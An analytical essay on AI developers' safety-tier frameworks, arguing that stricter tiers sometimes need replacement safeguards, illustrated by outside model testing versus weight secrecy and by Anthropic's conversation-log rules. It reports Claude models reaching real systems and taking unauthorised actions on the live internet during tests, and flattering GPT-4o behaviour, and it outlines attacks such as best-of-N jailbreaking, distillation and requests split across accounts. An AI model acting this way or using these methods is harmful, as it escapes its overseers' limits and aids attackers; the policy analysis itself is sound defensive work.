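# When stricter AI risk tiers need different safeguards rather than more of them

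## How AI risk tiers stack safeguards, and when an added safeguard raises risk

An AI risk tier is a level in a developer's safety framework that calls for a given set of safeguards. A model's tier depends on what it can do or how people use it. A safeguard is any technical, procedural or organisational measure meant to lower risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, a rule that two employees must approve access to a model, or a contract with outside testers. Twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They describe each tier as an if-then rule. If a measured risk reaches a set threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching threshold, and a developer that cannot manage this should pause.

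Developers usually describe a stricter tier as the tier below plus stronger protection, and often that is right. But if a measure that lowers risk at one tier raises it at the next, the developer has to narrow, move or replace that measure instead of keeping it and adding more.

### Tiers in published frameworks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023 and named its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures for training and deploying models safely. These measures guarded against misuse and theft, especially theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline, with security that would probably stop most opportunistic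 attackers. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and theft by attackers without state backing, and expected ASL-4 security to stop states.

The required safeguards rose from ASL-N to ASL-N+1 when a model reached a capability threshold. For instance, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards. Security requirements and measures against misuse could rise separately. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needed ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, but not the ASL-3 measures against misuse.

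From early on, Anthropic described stricter safeguards as building on existing ones. In plans from October 2024, kept on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) described many of its ASL-3 security measures as "enhancing our existing ASL-2 controls". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It keeps the ASL label for protections already in place, but for future tiers it calls for an argument that the model is safe instead of a list of controls. Most of the language still describes additions to earlier safeguards. For models that could stand in for the rare experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections" over a wider range of uses. It recommends that the whole industry take measures similar to those of the tier below, "but to a higher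 standard", so that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to bypass them. For models that automate research, it wants the measures against sabotage by AI systems applied "to a greater degree".

Anthropic is looser in two passages. It allows that the specifics of its ASL-3 protections may change as long as they stay equally or more robust. It also expects the argument that a model won't carry out sabotage to rest at first on the model being too weak to do so. That argument will no longer hold as models improve, and much of the case will then have to rest on monitoring, code review and limits on what a model can access.

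OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model opens a new route. High models need safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical models also need safeguards against misuse and misalignment during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards but warns against treating them as a "definitive checklist". In 2025 it had not yet written a standard for the Critical tier, and it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had.

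The Critical tier came into use in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a coming model, Astra, might have reached it in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, and the company released the model two days later with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as "significantly strengthened" protections. The changes described in August were mostly additions: stronger isolation for code that models write, and monitoring of all Astra's work with software tools, whereas the rule for somewhat weaker models covered such work only during training and evaluation. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its existing framework, which in May it had called the foundation of its risk management (OpenAI, 2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI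 risk* had arranged safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

The plainest cumulative wording comes from RAND, an American research organisation, rather than from an AI developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, SL4 most of the routine operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The SL3 benchmark starts with "all controls from SL1 and SL2", and the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks open in the same way. The benchmarks list two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. However, RAND offers them as a rough tool and accepts that an organisation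 may reach similar goals "in a slightly different way".

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a preliminary design. The design starts from a network with no connection to the internet or any other network, though it may span several sites joined by encrypted links. The network contains weight enclaves, which are further isolated areas that hold and run the protected weights, each in a single facility. Training a model, running it and studying its internals all happen in an enclave, where only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run. Experiments that AI models write and carry out themselves run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.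 Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave, so that copying out the weights would take impractically long even if other defences failed. Transfers too large for this limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

### The cumulative assumption

In cumulative tiers, each stricter level keeps every safeguard of the level below and adds more. This design assumes that any set of safeguards that is adequate at one tier can be made adequate at the next by adding to it. A set is adequate if the expected harm that remains with those safeguards in place stays under the ceiling that the framework accepts. The assumption fails if some set that is adequate at one tier cannot be made adequate at the next by additions alone, so that the developer has to remove or change a safeguard it already contains.

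The claim that total protection must rise as models become more dangerous is not in dispute. It is weaker than the claim that each tier must keep every safeguard from the tiers below, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer can accept the weaker claim and still hold that the best protection at a higher tier leaves out a measure that was useful at a lower one.

The RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI documents rely on the assumption to different degrees. RAND's benchmarks rely on it most, since they carry forward all earlier controls as a block. Anthropic's current policy carries forward kinds of measure, on the presumption that each has a stronger setting. This leaves room to change details, but makes little allowance for a measure that does damage when strengthened. OpenAI commits mainly to reducing the risk of severe harm sufficiently, and to starting safeguards earlier for Critical models.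 It could replace one safeguard with another without breaking these commitments.

There are good reasons to build tiers cumulatively. RAND points out that different kinds of attack are independent paths to the weights, so heavy spending on software security does not make up for poor physical security. Dropping a safeguard may therefore reopen a path. A list that only grows is also easy for outsiders to check. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification, and that when a company gives no reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell this from legitimate adaptation.

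But stacking assumes that safeguards do not work against each other, which the frameworks seldom state. RAND's SL3 benchmark, for example, covers both insiders and outside hackers. The measures needed against each group only partly overlap, so RAND included every measure needed against either. This is safe as long as no measure against one group makes the other group's work easier.

### A safeguard that lowers one risk and raises another

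Some safeguards make attacks harder but also hinder some defensive work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limits on the model's hacking ability would also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own vulnerabilities.

A small model shows when such a safeguard is worth having. Suppose that it lowers the chance of one harm by *a* and raises the chance of another by *b*, and that the harms have sizes *H*₁ and *H*₂. Then:

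net value = *a* × *H*₁ − *b* × *H*₂

The result is positive as long as the second harm is less than *a*/*b* times as large as the first.

In outside testing, a developer gives people from other organisations access to a model so that they can look for flaws. The figures in this example are invented and don't show how well real testing works. Outside testing cuts the chance of an undetected flaw by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that the model leaks by 0.1 percentage points. On-site testing, where the same people work on the developer's premises and machines, cuts the chance of an undetected flaw by 1.5 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by 0.01 percentage points.

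| Invented example | Harm from a flaw | Harm from a leak | Saves | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier, outside testing | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | +1.9 |
| Lower tier, on-site testing | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.01 | +1.49 |
| Higher tier, outside testing | 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Higher tier, on-site testing | 1,000 | 50,000 | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| Higher tier, both | 1,000 | 50,000 | 35 at most | 55 | −20 at best |

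At the lower tier, both kinds of testing are worth doing, and ordinary outside testing is slightly better. At the higher tier, ordinary outside testing does net harm, while on-site testing is still worth doing. The last row shows the effect of cumulative tiers. A developer that keeps ordinary outside testing and adds on-site testing ends up worse off than one that switches, and worse off than one that does no outside testing at all.

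Higher stakes alone do not make outside testing raise risk. If both harms grew five-hundredfold, testing would still be worthwhile, because only the ratio between them matters. In the example, testing raises risk once a leak is more than 20 times as bad as a flaw. It could also raise risk when the harms are equal, if better attackers pushed the added chance of a leak above 2 percentage points.

There is some reason to think the ratio shifts between tiers. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security. It reasoned that the weapons threat at that tier involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's restrictions across the board) is more likely than theft to cause that. This reasoning makes flaws in the released product the larger worry at ASL-3. Thiergart and colleagues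 consider a developer close to automating AI research. They expect the value of its models to come increasingly from internal research and less from serving customers, and they expect states to have strong incentives to steal them. A leak is also hard to undo, because a developer can often patch a flaw after release but cannot recall a stolen copy. These arguments don't give a figure for the ratio, so the 50 in the example is only illustrative.

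Someone who favours cumulative tiers could fairly reply that the developer should keep outside testing and add a safeguard that makes leaks less likely. If that safeguard cut the added chance of a leak from 0.1 point to 0.03, the expected harm from leaks would fall from 50 to 15, and testing would again have a net benefit of 5. The assumption allows for any addition, so it would still hold. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether such an addition exists for a given safeguard, because that depends on the details of the case.

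The model's result also depends heavily on numbers that are hard to estimate. With the higher-tier harms, outside testing breaks even at an added leak risk of 0.04 percentage points, and it seems unlikely that anyone can estimate the risk from a particular group of testers to within a few hundredths of a point. Developers also don't publish a usable risk ceiling to compare the result with. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. A judgement that a safeguard has become harmful will nearly always rest on a rough comparison of the risk it adds with the risk it removes, and it deserves more trust when the difference is large.

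### What counts as a real conflict

A safeguard conflicts with a stricter tier when three things are true:

- The measure does net harm at that tier, in the sense of the model above.
- Doing it better does not cure this. More skill, more money or extra protection around the measure still leave the balance negative.
- The tier still needs the function of the safeguard, meaning the job it does, such as finding flaws or detecting misuse.

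Where all three hold, it makes sense for the developer to replace the measure at the stricter tier with a different one that serves the same function.

A safeguard can be burdensome without raising risk. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches, and RAND expects SL4 to sacrifice more productivity and convenience than lower levels do. A company may resist a safeguard for such reasons, but they don't make the safeguard dangerous. Delay can raise risk, however, if it holds up safety research. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met its new security rules, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests that some of that work had stopped too. Moving that work first was an ordinary way to shorten the delay, and it let OpenAI keep the isolation.

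Many safeguards, such as guarding data centres, only need to be strengthened at stricter tiers. At SL3, RAND wants data centres locked or guarded at all times. It adds more guards and a log of every entry at SL4, and supervised access for everyone at SL5. The SL3 measures would be too weak for SL5, but they don't conflict with its requirements.

Other requirements lapse because they no longer have anything to apply to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards institute, adding guidance "without replacing base requirements". One control in the catalogue requires organisations to put publicly accessible parts of a system on a separate subnetwork. The draft marks that choice "Not applicable", since a network cut off from the outside has no publicly accessible parts. This departs slightly from strict stacking,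 but it creates no conflict, and the requirement doesn't need a replacement.

The hardest part of applying the test is telling whether a change improves a measure or replaces it. On-site testing could be seen as a careful form of outside testing, in which case the example contains no conflict. A workable rule is to check whether the change takes something away. Longer engagements and better-vetted testers only add to the measure. Moving the testers on site ends their access from elsewhere and, in the invented figures, gives up half a percentage point of protection against flaws. Under a strict reading of cumulative tiers, the developer could offer on-site testing but could not withdraw the old arrangement.

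## Outside testers and the secrecy of model weights

Developers test their own models at length and can see more of them than outside testers can, but they work fast and under commercial pressure, and they miss things. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

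Anyone could have found that flaw, because the update was already public. Before release, finding flaws is the job of a small group of specialist organisations. METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that such testers confirm or contradict the developer's own results, try methods the developer has not used, and supply expertise it may lack.

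Preparing for outside review can also lead insiders to notice problems they had missed. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. While assembling files for METR, staff had come across a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is modest evidence for outside review, because METR did not find the fourth incident itself and a better internal search might have.

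The same incidents show that outsiders also bring risks. All four happened in tests that one outside partner built. A configuration mistake connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) proposed three levels of access for testers, which Hurel and colleagues adopted.

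- **Black-box access (AL1).** Testers send prompts and read the replies. They get only basic documentation.
- **Grey-box access (AL2).** Testers also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next piece of text. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their choice, and they learn more about how the developer trained it.
- **White-box access (AL3).** Testers can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes on the way to a reply. They also see the developer's internal test results.

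Black-box testing catches flaws that show up in replies. But testers can try only a limited number of prompts, their habits influence which ones they choose, and they may misjudge why the model answered as it did. Fine-tuning a model helps testers bring out abilities it does not normally show. This matters most when customers can also fine-tune the model, since they could bring out the same abilities.

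With white-box access, testers can inspect the mechanisms behind a reply and design attacks around them. They can also train the model towards their own objectives to look for hidden behaviour. Charnock and colleagues consider this the most accurate kind of evaluation and the most dangerous for security. Testers can endanger the weights without having a copy, because activations and gradients (values that show how small changes inside the model would change its output) can help someone reconstruct parts of the model, and potentially the weights themselves.

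*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations so far have had only black-box access. Testers have seldom received the kind of access that most threatens the weights, which may be one reason outside testing and secrecy have coexisted fairly easily.

### RUSI's ratings of the risks

In a study published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, Hurel and colleagues try to set out which kinds of access create which risks. They draw on 39 experts and three online workshops held between October and December 2025, with participants from AI developers, testing organisations, governments and civil society. Google, one of the developers that would have to grant the access, funded the work, though they argue against blanket restrictions and for a shared way of matching protection to risk.

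The study names seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the testing ends

It treats using the model to cause real-world harm as a possible outcome of these. A matrix then rates each kind of access against each risk. The summary counts six kinds of access and the main text counts seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it splits some kinds further. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means that the access helps the attack but isn't the main route, and a low rating means that its contribution is indirect or limited.

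| Access given to testers | Theft | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

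Hurel and colleagues regard permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall. But for a developer mainly worried about theft, letting testers read the internals is the harder problem. The developer can have testers alter a separate copy in a closed environment, so their changes never reach the model in use. Once testers have read out the weights, however, the developer cannot make them secret again. The tests most likely to uncover hidden behaviour are therefore hard to reconcile with a tier meant to prevent theft.

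Even queries carry a medium rating for theft risk, because someone who sends enough of them can train a copycat model on the replies, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

These ratings are expert judgements, which the study calls indicative, and they do not include probabilities. Many of the incidents they are based on did not involve testers. The study also leaves out open models and government testers, so it cannot show whether either would be a safer way to get outside scrutiny.

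### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights allows more outside scrutiny than any other arrangement, because anyone can then study the model in full without permission or a contract. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek's open release of R1, which let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best of its time.

Publishing weights is also irreversible. When outsiders found the problem with GPT-4o, OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open models come with "no undo button". Users can switch off filters that sit outside the model, and with enough fine-tuning they can remove any protection the developer trained into it.

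This weakens the case for publishing as a way to find flaws. Finding a flaw is useful partly because the developer can then fix it. With open weights, the developer can fix the next version, but people who prefer the flawed one can keep using it. Özcan and colleagues therefore want openness to depend on how well a developer has shown that a model is safe, and Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, with partial access first. Both proposals accept that some models should stay closed, at least for a time. A tier that exists to keep the weights secret rules out publishing them, so the developer has to get outside scrutiny another way.

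### Leaks through people with approved access

The clearest case of weights leaking through approved outsiders is from February 2023, when Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model without restricting what they could do with the files. The full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Giving testers the weights is much riskier than letting them query a model on the developer's servers.

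A more recent case involved unauthorized use of a model rather than theft of its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a limited number of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents. The source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site.

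Citing Bloomberg's reporting, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment, but did not confirm the details.

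None of these reports says that anyone copied the weights, and the group apparently did not use the model for hacking. But the case shows how access spreads. About 40 companies were due to receive the model, and David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was almost inevitable. Testing organisations are much smaller, and a developer can vet a dozen testers far more thoroughly than the staff of 40 companies. So the Mythos case is stronger evidence of the risk of wide early access than of the risk of testing.

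### Testing a model on an isolated network

At lower tiers, developers can continue remote testing and make it more secure. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let testers work through a restricted interface. Hurel and colleagues also recommend security screening, hardware login keys, records of each session, and credentials that expire automatically. Each of these measures adds to the existing arrangement, as cumulative tiers require.

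The isolated network in the draft SL5 standard would prevent remote testing even without a rule against it. Thiergart and colleagues require the network's access points to be inside hardened facilities, so a tester in another building with an ordinary internet connection could not send the model a prompt.

Two further rules would hamper testers even if they could connect. One bans interactive coding in a weight enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. This would greatly slow researchers who study a model's internals, because they often decide each step after seeing the result of the last. The draft also calls for screening all outside material that a model might read, including prompts and evaluation data, and it lists jailbreak attempts among the things to block. Red-teamers would bring collections of jailbreaks, which human reviewers could let through only after reading them.

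The developer could not solve this by adding protection to the remote connection, because the network's security depends on having no such connection. An attacker who took over a tester's computer would still have a way in. Putting a copy of the model on a less protected server for testers would defeat the enclave's purpose by moving the weights out of it. The need to find flaws remains, and probably grows. Remote testing therefore meets the conditions for a real conflict, at least for a model that the developer uses only internally.

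The conflict is much weaker if the developer also sells access to the model. Customers then send it prompts from outside the company every day, and testers can do the same. But the developers Thiergart and colleagues have in mind may never release their best models. Company staff might be the only people who ever use those models, so outsiders would have no chance to find a flaw by chance, as they did with GPT-4o.

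### On-site, government and code-only testing

The nearest substitute is on-site evaluation, which Charnock and colleagues name as a way to allow deep access at less risk. It would suit prompt-based testing well, since the draft standard allows queries to the model from other parts of the protected network. That network can include offices far from the data centre, so testers could work at a terminal in one of them.

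They would work slowly, however. Anyone without the highest clearance in the draft needs a constant escort who has it, and the developer must log everything the visitor does. Few employees would hold that clearance, so escorts would be scarce. Testers would also lose some independence, because the developer would own the machines, decide when they could visit, and know every question they asked. A developer acting in good faith might not abuse this, but outsiders would have to take more on trust. The testing would lose less depth than speed, though the ban on interactive coding would still hinder work on the model's internals.

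Government testers have an advantage in vetting, because officials who already hold a government clearance have passed stricter checks than a private company's. Thiergart and colleagues describe their own clearance scheme as the best a private company can do to imitate a government one, and they doubt whether it is enough. Some governments also have experience testing models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

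But a government has its own priorities. The US administration refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, and it may give less attention to flaws that matter to the public but don't threaten the state. Government testers are independent of the developer's commercial interests, but they work for a government that may want the same model for its own purposes. SL5 is meant to keep out foreign intelligence services, so a developer may also hesitate to admit officials from another country, even an allied one.

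Official testers have accidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's testing in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. An isolated network would have prevented the accident, but the test could not have been run on one.

A developer could also let testers send code instead of people. The developer would check and sign the code, run it in the enclave and return the results. This could allow deep tests, including some on the model's internals, without showing the weights to anyone new. But testers would have to wait for a review each time they changed their code, and limits on outgoing data would restrict what they got back.

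Code-only testing also lets the developer see every test in advance, and the testers would not see the tests run. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can cryptographically prove their identity and configuration to a remote party. That would help, but testers would still need assurance about which model the chip had loaded.

Each of these options is worse than ordinary remote testing in some way, but their weaknesses differ, so a developer could reasonably combine them. For example, government testers could do the most sensitive work on site, and independent groups could supply code for the rest. On-site testing would probably have to come first, because people exploring an unfamiliar model need to see one reply before they choose the next prompt.

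### Whether insiders can replace outsiders

A company can also improve its own testers so much that it needs outsiders less. Many developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, and Anthropic includes them in its ASL-3 protections. For models able to automate research, Anthropic also wants its internal red-teaming to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

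This seems achievable as far as skill goes. Insiders know how the safeguards work, can use internal access that no bounty hunter gets, and can have AI models generate attacks in large numbers. A bounty programme draws many people with different backgrounds, who try things that a single team might not think of. It is hard to say in advance which advantage is greater, and Anthropic can find out only while both groups test the same safeguards. It would therefore have to keep the bounty running at least long enough for a fair comparison. The result would apply only to jailbreaks of released products, and would be little evidence of whether insiders are as good as outsiders at finding hidden goals in a model that no outsider has used.

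Training an internal team doesn't make it independent. Employees who find a serious flaw may have to tell their managers that a valuable project should stop. Even if they are candid, people outside the company cannot easily tell whether a report of no flaws is honest or just convenient. An outside tester's report is more credible because the tester has less to lose from bad news, though testers who depend on developers for access and income also face pressure.

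In the same part of its policy, Anthropic also calls for at least one outside expert to review its written risk reports. That restores some independence, but a reviewer of documents judges the tests that the company chose to run. Even a company with excellent internal red-teamers would benefit from a few outsiders with direct access to the model, chosen more for their independence than for their skill.

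The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. According to Hurel and colleagues, the developers that have signed it commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. A signatory that replaced all outside testers with its own staff would struggle to show that it met this commitment.

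The Code does not define how much access is sufficient. A developer with an isolated network could argue that supervised visits are enough, and testers could reply that a few escorted days give them neither sufficient access nor sufficient time. Hurel and colleagues don't try to settle the question. Settling it before a developer builds such a network would help, because rooms and terminals for visitors are easier to plan than to add later.

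### The cost to safety research

Strict security also shuts out many of a developer's own researchers, and arguably safety research suffers the most. There is no general theory of how to make advanced models safe, so researchers learn largely by experimenting on the most capable model they can get. Much of the most promising work, such as finding ways to monitor a model that may be working against its developer, needs many people to run many kinds of experiment on the newest models. Each additional person or kind of experiment gives a thief another opportunity, so a developer that tightens security has to cut back on the access this research needs.

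Delays add up as researchers wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools. They may not be able to take detailed results out of the enclave, because the data could reveal something about the weights. They can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and they may not be allowed to use the newest model as an assistant.

The reply is that slower research is a small drawback compared with letting thieves get a model that could help cause a catastrophe. Thieves can train away a stolen model's refusals, which would undo much of what the safety researchers achieved in that copy. Someone can accept both the argument and the reply, and treat the argument as a reason to prepare for the delays rather than to do without the security.

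The reply is convincing for models that are that dangerous. It is weaker if security comes so early that it slows research on models that could do little harm if stolen, or if the delay means the developer deploys a model before anyone understands it. A developer that cannot study its model properly can also postpone deployment, but competition may make that unlikely.

The claim that safety research suffers *more* than other research is less clear and rests on judgement rather than measurement. The draft SL5 standard gives it some support, since it confines research into a model's internals to the enclave but lets experiments written by AI models run outside it without full human review. But the standard also confines training to the enclave, so work on making models more capable would slow down too.

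Developers can reduce the burden, as OpenAI did with Astra by moving safety work first. The draft standard also lets researchers use less dangerous models outside the enclaves. Independent researchers can work on open models, which Casper and colleagues estimate are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Methods developed on weaker models may carry over to stronger ones. But researchers have to test the strongest model itself to find out whether it deceives its developer, and under SL5 they can do so only on the protected network.

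## Customer conversation logs and zero data retention

Businesses send AI models a lot of confidential material, such as patient records or unpublished accounts. Some protect it through zero data retention, an arrangement that requires the provider's approval and under which the provider does not store prompts or replies after the model answers. Without this arrangement, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic made exceptions to zero retention to meet legal duties and combat misuse, and it still kept the results of its safety classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or reply looks harmful.

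On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its strongest models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires everything customers send to these models, and everything they get back, to be stored for 30 days, including when customers reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. "Covered Model" is Anthropic's label for a model that has crossed a capability threshold calling for extra safeguards, so it works as a risk tier. *Covered Models* lists three versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and three of Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model with more protection against misuse in hacking and biology.

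Customers with zero retention could keep it for older models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

The 30-day rule departed from cumulative tiers because customers lost a protection at the stricter tier that they had at the one below. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. In the report, Anthropic still called the rule essential for catching attacks that span many requests.

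### Attacks spread over many requests

Under zero retention, automated filters still check each request as it arrives and can block it. But the provider then discards the text, so it cannot compare it with the next request.

Suppose someone wants to steal a hospital's patient records and has the logins of two employees at an unrelated firm. On Monday the attacker uses one account to ask about known weaknesses in a brand of remote-access software. On Wednesday the attacker uses the other account to ask for a script that checks which version of the software a server runs. A week later, the attacker asks what a certain security product records and how to move large folders over a slow connection. Any systems administrator might ask these things, so the requests look suspicious only to someone who sees all of them and notices that the same hospital's addresses appear twice.

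Making the filter stricter would not help much. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 projects involving such questions is malicious, and that each question is three times as common in malicious projects as in innocent ones. After one question, the chance that the project is malicious is about 3 in 10,000, so a filter that blocked the question would stop more than 3,000 honest projects for every attack. After eight such questions, the odds are 3⁸ (6,561) to about 10,000, a probability of roughly 40%, which is high enough to justify human review. The real gain from seeing the questions together is smaller, because this calculation treats each one as independent evidence, and an administrator who is replacing a remote-access system will ask several of them.

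Anthropic also gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Another example is a thief with a stolen login, whose requests may look ordinary one at a time but don't fit the account's usual pattern. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic described in September. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case shows that attacks of this kind happen, but not how many of them a check of single requests would miss.

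A provider might not need to keep the full text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time. That information could be classifier results, which Anthropic kept under zero retention. These might be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, which would probably leave a long run of suspicious results. They would do little in the hospital example, where no single request looks bad and the revealing detail is an address in the text.

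The case for 30 days in particular is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that this means 30 days. A patient attacker could spread the work over three months.

### Stored conversations as a target

Stored conversations can leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. The mistake was elementary, so the incident is weak evidence about the chance of a leak at a more careful company.

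Courts can also demand stored conversations. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero retention, whose conversations it had never stored. A promise to delete after 30 days gives less protection, since a court can suspend the deletion. Anthropic's rule has exceptions for data that the law requires it to keep and for conversations that its safety systems have flagged.

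By default, Anthropic does not let employees read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log that they cannot alter records each time they do.

This did not solve the problem for many customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were not cleared to see them.

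Both risks probably grow with the model's abilities. A stronger model is more useful to attackers, and customers are likely to trust it with more sensitive work, which makes the logs more valuable to steal. There are no figures on which risk grows faster. But if Anthropic is right about split attacks, immediate deletion meets the conditions for a real conflict at this tier. Deleting the text faster or more thoroughly would only make detection harder, and customers would still need confidentiality, which would have to come from some other measure.

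### Storage under the customer's control

OpenAI was first to propose one, previewing a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, less than three months after the 30-day rule took effect. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses. Anthropic says it worked out the design with more than 100 customers.

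With all its options switched on, Anthropic's system works as follows:

1. The customer sends a prompt, and the usual filters check it on arrival.
2. The prompt and the reply go into cloud storage that the customer controls. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
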